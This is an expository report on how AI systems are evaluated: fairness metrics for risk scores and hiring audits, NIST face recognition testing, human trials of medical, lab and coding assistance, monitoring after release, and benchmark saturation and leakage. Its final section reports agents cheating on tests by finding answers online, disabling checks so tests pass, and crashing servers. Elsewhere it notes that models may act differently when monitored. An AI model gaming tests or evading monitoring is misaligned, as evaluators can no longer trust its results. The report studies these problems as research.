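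In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

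Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They consider three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that a fifth of the people in each group with a score of 0.2 reoffend. The average score among people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score among people who don't.

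A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Let *y* be the average score of the people who reoffend and *x* that of the people who don't. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

*p = p·y + (1 − p)·x*, which gives *p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)*.

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 make the division impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

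More accurate prediction makes the conflict less harmful. With a precision of 98% and a miss rate of 2%, the false positive rates in the invented example would fall to 2% and 0.5%. One group's rate would still be four times the other's, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5.

### Choosing a measure, or questioning the base rates

One reply to the theorem is to choose the measure that suits the decision. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a reasonable aim in hiring or admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predictions of crime. When a high-risk label leads to a harsher sentence, false positives deserve particular attention. If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average

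*12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months*

longer than such people in group B. When the label leads to extra support, the people with most to lose are those the tool misses.

Chouldechova tested whether criminal records explain the gap in high-risk labels between Black and white defendants who didn't reoffend. Before adjustment, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were 1.7 times as high. Those factors therefore account for part of the gap, but this analysis doesn't show whether the rest is unjustified.

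Context narrows the choice between definitions of fairness but doesn't always settle it. A judge has good reason to want "high-risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to want the same chance of avoiding the label as anyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one definition over another.

Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong, because arrest records miss many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose half of each group in the invented example actually reoffends, but police catch all the reoffenders in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The records will show the same base rates as before, 50% and 20%.

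The theorem still holds, since it applies to whatever outcome the auditor uses, but this problem may make every measure based on that outcome wrong. Some of the people counted as false positives in group B would be offenders whom the police never caught. An auditor can't correct for this without separate evidence about how often each group's offences go undetected.

### What New York requires employers to measure

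New York City avoided much of this difficulty by requiring audits to examine only selection. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to *Null Compliance*, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

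For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median. This rate can hide a disparity if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because groups with equal scoring rates can have very different shares of their members in the top 5%.

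The law doesn't require error rates, so an audit doesn't have to show whether the tool rejects good candidates from one group more often than from another. The law also leaves out age and disability. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unstable. In the published audits, these omissions removed 20% of the impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. Pooling data from several employers can help with small numbers, and the rules allow it when those employers use the same vendor's model.

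The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with a very low one. The city expects publicity to push employers towards fairer tools and let applicants avoid unfair ones. But applicants can't tell from an audit whether a human recruiter would treat them any better, because nobody has to audit recruiters.

### The missing reports

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

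A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, so these figures don't show that about 95% of the employers did. Some had no job openings in New York at the time, although only 5% of the 267 with openings had a report. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have sent its notice by email. It may also be waiting for an auditor, unaware of the law, or hiding a bad result. The students may also have missed some reports, as the researchers found two more when they wrote to employers.

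Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only the one that gives it more weight has to commission an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no report and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

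Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories but removed it before the study began, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. If employers tend to keep bad results private, the average published ratio will be higher than the average across all audits, even if every auditor did the calculation carefully.

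Employers have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a low published ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. That risk may now be falling at the federal level. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the government planned to finish rescinding parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

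Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for unequal outcomes doesn't come from the guidelines, so employers would still face some legal risk without them. Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) reports that experts advise employers to keep measuring such outcomes. New York's audit requirement doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, so employers there would have to calculate the same ratios even if the rule were withdrawn.

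### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. The responsible city department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

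The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the audits, the data and the auditors' independence. None of these violations has been proved, but such a large difference between two reviews of the same material means that at least one of them was unreliable as a measurement. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

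All 32 companies had published something, so neither review shows how many others should have. *Null Compliance* attributes part of the problem to the law, which it describes as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller disagreed, concluding that the department had this power but rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without first receiving a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

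### One protocol for face recognition

Face recognition also raises fears of racial bias, but its testers have agreed on much more. The software scores how similar the faces in two photographs are. If the score reaches a threshold, it treats the faces as the same person's. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

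NIST has tested face recognition software for years. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the agency's first large study of demographic differences. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

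False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. False positive rates were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for middle-aged adults. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Some of the most accurate programs for searching a database had no detectable differences in false positives between groups.

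Most systems in use apply one threshold to everybody, so NIST keeps the threshold fixed and reports false positives and false negatives for each group. Many earlier academic studies instead compared false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, which hides differences in false positives and misstates the false negatives that users would experience.

NIST also continues to test new algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* compares false positive rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, using a threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. For each algorithm, it reports the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's. Because one unusual group can dominate that ratio, it also reports the worst rate relative to the average, and measures inequality across all the groups with the Gini coefficient, which economists often apply to incomes.

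Such tests have also had an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, since 2024. According to ISO (2024), it covers how to record people's demographic characteristics, choose a threshold, calculate differences and ratios, estimate uncertainty and decide how many people to test. Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement* reports that the standard won unanimous approval. An official at the US Transportation Security Administration, which uses the technology, praised it, as did Joy Buolamwini, a prominent critic of bias in face analysis. ISO already lists it for revision.

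### Why agreement came more easily

The software only has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The standard excludes programs that guess someone's emotions, age or gender from a face. Grother and colleagues make a similar distinction, and complain that people often cite two studies of gender classifiers as evidence about face recognition, which those studies didn't test.

NIST also knows the right answers when it tests face recognition, apart from occasional errors in the records. A passport office knows whose photograph it holds, whereas a company can't know how well a rejected applicant would have worked. NIST can choose how many matching and non-matching pairs to test, so it can measure both error rates without estimating how many impostors there are. It doesn't have to choose between error rates and precision, because it reports the errors and lets users decide which matter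 most. European standards writers have a harder job because they want to cover bias in many kinds of AI system.

NIST keeps its test photographs private, so developers can't train on them. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the tests as independent, repeatable and free for developers. Employers in New York, by contrast, hire their own auditors and publish their own results.

Agreement on how to measure a gap has not removed it. Grother reports that false positive rates still vary between groups for most of the algorithms submitted. He stresses that the tests do not certify products, and he gives an example of why a good test result isn't enough. Suppose a database contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and false matches happen only within a group. If the chance of a false match is 1 in 100,000 for the first group and 1 in 10 million for the second, a search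 for someone who isn't in the database will on average produce

*20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2* and *80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008*

false matches, respectively. After 1,000 searches from each group, the system will have wrongly matched about 200 people from the first and 8 from the second. The numbers depend on who is in the database and whom the operator searches for, as well as on the algorithm.

When police use face recognition software to generate leads, they often set no threshold. The system then returns a fixed number of candidates for every search, even if the person isn't in the database, and an officer has to decide whether any of them is the right person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. One of those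 arrested was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage had shown that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

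## Trials with people and field tests: whether test scores predict results in use

Most test scores leave out the user. The error rates of face recognition software, for example, don't show what a police officer will do with the possible matches it returns. To find out whether a score has predictive validity, meaning that it predicts results outside the test, researchers have to let people use the system and measure what happens. They have done this for medical advice, laboratory work and programming, and people mostly got less from the models than the test scores suggested.

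### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read short descriptions of a medical problem. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

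The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and to simulated patients (played by GPT-4o) who consulted the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
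| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models alone thus scored at least 60 percentage points higher than people using them at naming conditions, and at least 12 points higher at choosing the level of care. People without a model chose the level of care about as well as people with one and were better at naming conditions.

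The transcripts help explain why. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and often missed one because people had left out symptoms. People's final answers included a relevant condition only half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

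Part of the gap in identifying conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition it named was on the doctors' list. People named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that named more had more chances to be right. The scoring for choice of care doesn't have this problem.

Two cheaper tests, benchmark questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. The Oxford researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients were little better at predicting the results. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right care either every time or never, whereas real people varied. A ten-point increase in accuracy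 among simulated patients was associated with an increase of only two or three points among real people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

The participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic.

### Laboratory work

Language models outperform experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices, who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

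The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.76).

That doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without the models and 40% with them, but so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

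Other results suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (*p* = 0.059), and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). It deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. The interval includes the doubling they had originally expected, so the trial doesn't rule that out.

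Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. Novices, unlike experts, may not know what to ask or how to spot a bad answer. For the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to show than to describe. Poor use of the models may also have contributed, as 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

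### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In practice, a project's maintainers also have to accept the fix. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, therefore asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

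METR also gave the maintainers 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

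The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error margins imply, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. That figure is based on only 47 human fixes, so its standard error is about 7 points. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted could have an adjusted score from about 42% to 62%.

Failing the automated tests predicted maintainers' judgments much better than passing them did. METR had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found good fixes for only one of the problems. Passing the tests seems to be necessary for acceptance but far from sufficient.

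The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports another comparison by METR, which measured tasks by how long they would take a person. The tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate were about 50 minutes long when success was determined by automated tests and about 8 minutes long when it was determined by the maintainers.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. A company that lets its model revise its work could see a smaller gap, but it would have to measure the gap itself.

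### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In early 2025, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. At about that time, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later update by METR (2026). Benchmark scores can't be compared directly with changes in working time, but few people would have predicted a slowdown from these scores.

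METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by then, but considers these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting problems that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the measured speedup is probably too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have added to the problem.

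Asking people how much AI helps them requires no control group, but developers in the first trial greatly overestimated the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates.

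### Why hurricane forecasts are easier to check

Tests predict performance much better in weather forecasting. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that the model also did well in live forecasts of the 2026 storms. Up to 6 September, it predicted their paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

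The error in a forecast of a storm's path is the distance between where the model put the storm and where it went. The storm's actual path is known within days and hardly depends on anyone's opinion. It can't have been in the training data, because it didn't exist yet. Each storm also allows many forecasts, so a record builds up quickly, and researchers score the same forecast that forecasters use. By contrast, it may never become clear whether a patient who stayed at home should have gone to hospital.

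Repeated forecasts of one storm tend to share errors, like answers to questions about the same passage in a reading test. Forecasts from part of one season are therefore a smaller sample than their number suggests. More accurate forecasts of a storm's path also aren't evidence that people will leave the coast sooner.

### Putting users into the evaluation

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tries to include users in its tests. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check an application's intended functions. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that human testers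 can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. One task was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting confidential information. The others were to plan a meal around someone's diet and to plan a trip without inventing facts. Experts annotated 508 conversations. NIST's full report on the pilot gives example scores from 0 to 10 for how far three of the applications fell short of being valid and reliable, with higher scores meaning more risk:

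| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts made applications A and B look less risky than they did with ordinary users, and application C look more than twice as risky. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the difference by adding the same margin to every fixed-prompt score. Users and experts also disagreed about the same field tests. For B, the users' answers gave a risk score of 5.00 and the experts' labels gave 3.58, while for C the users' answers gave 2.03 and the experts' labels 3.56.

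These data are weak support for any general conclusion. There were only three fixed prompts for television, five for trips and eight for meals, and the scores have no error margins. NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each did a different task. The judgements were also often difficult. In one set, annotators said 185 times that an application had broken its rules, 445 times that it hadn't, and 111 times that they couldn't tell.

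NIST combines the results in a measurement tree, in which each score summarises the scores below it. The evaluator chooses how to summarise at each point, for example by taking the average or the maximum (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*). In the pilot's examples, the overall score always equals the highest of the three levels' scores. Application C gets 6.30, but an average would have given it 4.16. The tree at least makes this choice visible. Greenberg and colleagues think that, until someone works out how to include uncertainty, trees are better for describing systems than for comparing them.

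The field testers were still doing set tasks, and nobody checked afterwards whether they had cooked the meal or missed the train. ARIA's tests are therefore closer to real use, but ARIA doesn't show how well they predict results there. NIST doesn't offer ARIA as a certification. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for organisations that want to plan evaluations of this kind.

### Monitoring systems after release

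A company can also measure real use directly once its system is on the market. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published as report AI 800-4, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | What it tracks | An unsolved problem |
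|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to check against are often late, costly or missing. |
| Operational | Whether the service stays up and runs consistently | Records are scattered across many machines. |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Logs of use don't reveal what users intended. |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. |
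| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Rules change and differ between countries. |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | There are few settled measures of benefit to people. |

Rao and colleagues found that validated methods are still at an early stage. Practitioners lack trusted standards for what to measure, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. Companies also struggle to detect drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, and to decide how large a change should trigger a review. People can't check every output of a popular system, but it's unclear how to divide the checking between people and model graders.

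Two common sources of evidence are likely to be statistically biased. Pop-up surveys mostly get answers from unhappy users. Incident databases each use their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, so they can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often. They also miss harms spread thinly over thousands of people. Better records could help, but detailed logs can expose users' private information, and companies have little incentive to publish their failures.

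The NIST report collects what practitioners said and wrote but doesn't test any of the methods. It shows that many people who need these tools have no good grounds for trusting them, but it can't show which tools fail.

### Slow trials and fast-changing models

Trials with people can answer questions that benchmarks can't, but they take time. Participants in the biology trial attended for more than 22,000 hours in total. Field studies can also wait months for approval, as one expert at NIST's workshops complained.

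By the time results are published, developers have usually replaced the models tested. The Oxford trial collected its data between August and October 2024 and was published in February 2026. The biology trial took six months to publish, and its models changed while it was running, with participants getting GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few weeks. METR's study of code acceptance came out in March 2026, two weeks after OpenAI stopped using the benchmark involved, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason and recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

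None of these trials shows how much the models of December 2026 would help people. The Oxford researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether users would benefit. A newer model might ask about symptoms people forget to mention, or it might offer an even longer list of possible conditions. Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether users benefit, and the fees for participants came to only about £2,900. But the scenarios and their answers are now public, so doctors would need to write new ones.

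The control group may become the hardest part to arrange as more people depend on AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

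## Why measurement has fallen behind capability

Trials with people take so long that developers often replace the models being tested before the results come out. Benchmarks are quicker to run, but the best models can become too capable for a benchmark to measure only months after its makers have corrected its errors. Answers also leak into training data, agents find ways to score without doing the task, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Developers benefit from flattering results, and thorough tests of agents have become expensive.

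### How quickly tests wear out

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI was hiring for the project in September 2024, according to Scientific American. By April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the questions, so Epoch AI began a fourth tier that would challenge even professional mathematicians. It invited several dozen of them to a two-day meeting to finish the problems, and asked each to bring one that tests a technique from their own research.

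In July 2025 the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's announcement of the model, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98% and calls the tier saturated.

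Part of the last jump came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and deleted 7. Writing the tier took a few months and finding its errors took most of a year, but the corrected version lasted only about three months.

The Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, has lasted longer. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture and game development. After checks and some additions from other sources, the test had 240 projects, half of which had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's work. In October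 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed more than 94% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence of good grading if nearly every project failed, because two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41%, graders choosing at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so repeating the check on the newest agents would be much more informative.

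Both tests were very hard when they came out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 widely used language benchmarks and classed 29 as saturated. They compared the best score on each benchmark with the fifth best, and calculated

*saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)*.

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is clear.

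Their standard error is unusual because it uses the square root of the number of items, which stops very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a benchmark and the fifth best scores 86%, their method gives a saturation of 0.79, which they call high. Counting all 1,000 items would give 0.0005, which they call very low. When they counted every item in their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice. Their finding that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated is safer, because it depends mainly on the order.

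Benchmarks with items selected by experts held up better. Keeping test items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items, too few to tell whether it helps.

Saturation can leave a developer without a usable test for an important decision. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's first trial with programmers had already shown how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

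### What a leaked answer is worth

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reviews several ways of looking for test items that have leaked into training data. Researchers who have the training data can search it for the text of the items, though a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations. If they have only the model, they can give it the start of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also measure the probability the model assigns to the text. One such test compares the published order of the items with shuffled orders, because a model that has never seen the benchmark file should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant can hide these signs of leakage.

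Singh set up an experiment to measure how much a leak raises a model's score, which finding the leak doesn't show. It uses 2,048 small tasks, each a database query or short program with one value missing. The model chooses the value from four candidates. The correct choices are recorded only in a private list, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess. For each kind of task, Singh further trained two copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. One copy of each model learned the answers to half the tasks, and the other learned the rest. Singh could then compare the two copies on the same task, which rules out the explanation that the leaked tasks were easier.

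Model copies that hadn't seen an answer scored about 25%, as expected from guessing, while those that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher. Rewording the tasks hardly changed this advantage, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks used a different database layout or set of functions. An evaluator who paraphrases an old benchmark therefore can't assume the new version is free of contamination.

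The experiment is strong evidence that leaks can raise scores, but the size of the effect won't carry over to other benchmarks. Each copy trained on each answer 64 times, and Singh applied the extra training at only 28% to 44% of full strength. Other settings could have given very different results. A model can also solve many items on an ordinary benchmark without having trained on them, so a leak would raise its score by less.

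Epoch AI could check for a leak more simply, because OpenAI had access to only 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had access to all the problems but not to all the solutions. The model solved 42% of the problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld and 52% of the rest, a difference in the direction a leak would produce. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, though with so few problems only a large difference would have been significant.

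GPT-6 Astra's result is more convincing. Its score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems that remained after the corrections. Even if all seven deleted problems were among the 20 unseen ones, 13 unseen problems remained. The model missed at most one of them, so access to the other problems can't explain its score.

Security tests have shown a much larger drop on fresh material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new version of the benchmark that uses only weaknesses from the previous three months, and noze reports that the score fell to 39% without the older ones. The 61-point drop could mean that some of the older weaknesses were in the training data, that the new ones are harder to exploit, or both.

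Leaks and saturation also make each other worse, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains. If every leading model gets the same 900 of 1,000 items right, because those items are easy or leaked, only the remaining 100 can separate the models, so the benchmark compares them on far fewer items than its size suggests.

### Scoring without solving the task

An agent can also find an answer during the test, or satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its records of past agent tests for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator set it up, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, an agent can cheat without intending to deceive.

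| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (software weaknesses, internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | at least 4.8% |

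The known cases are too rare to change scores much on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but they could change scores substantially on CVE-Bench. If agents succeeded on 20% of CVE-Bench tasks overall, nearly a quarter of those successes would be false. The ranking of two models could also change if one used the shortcut more often.

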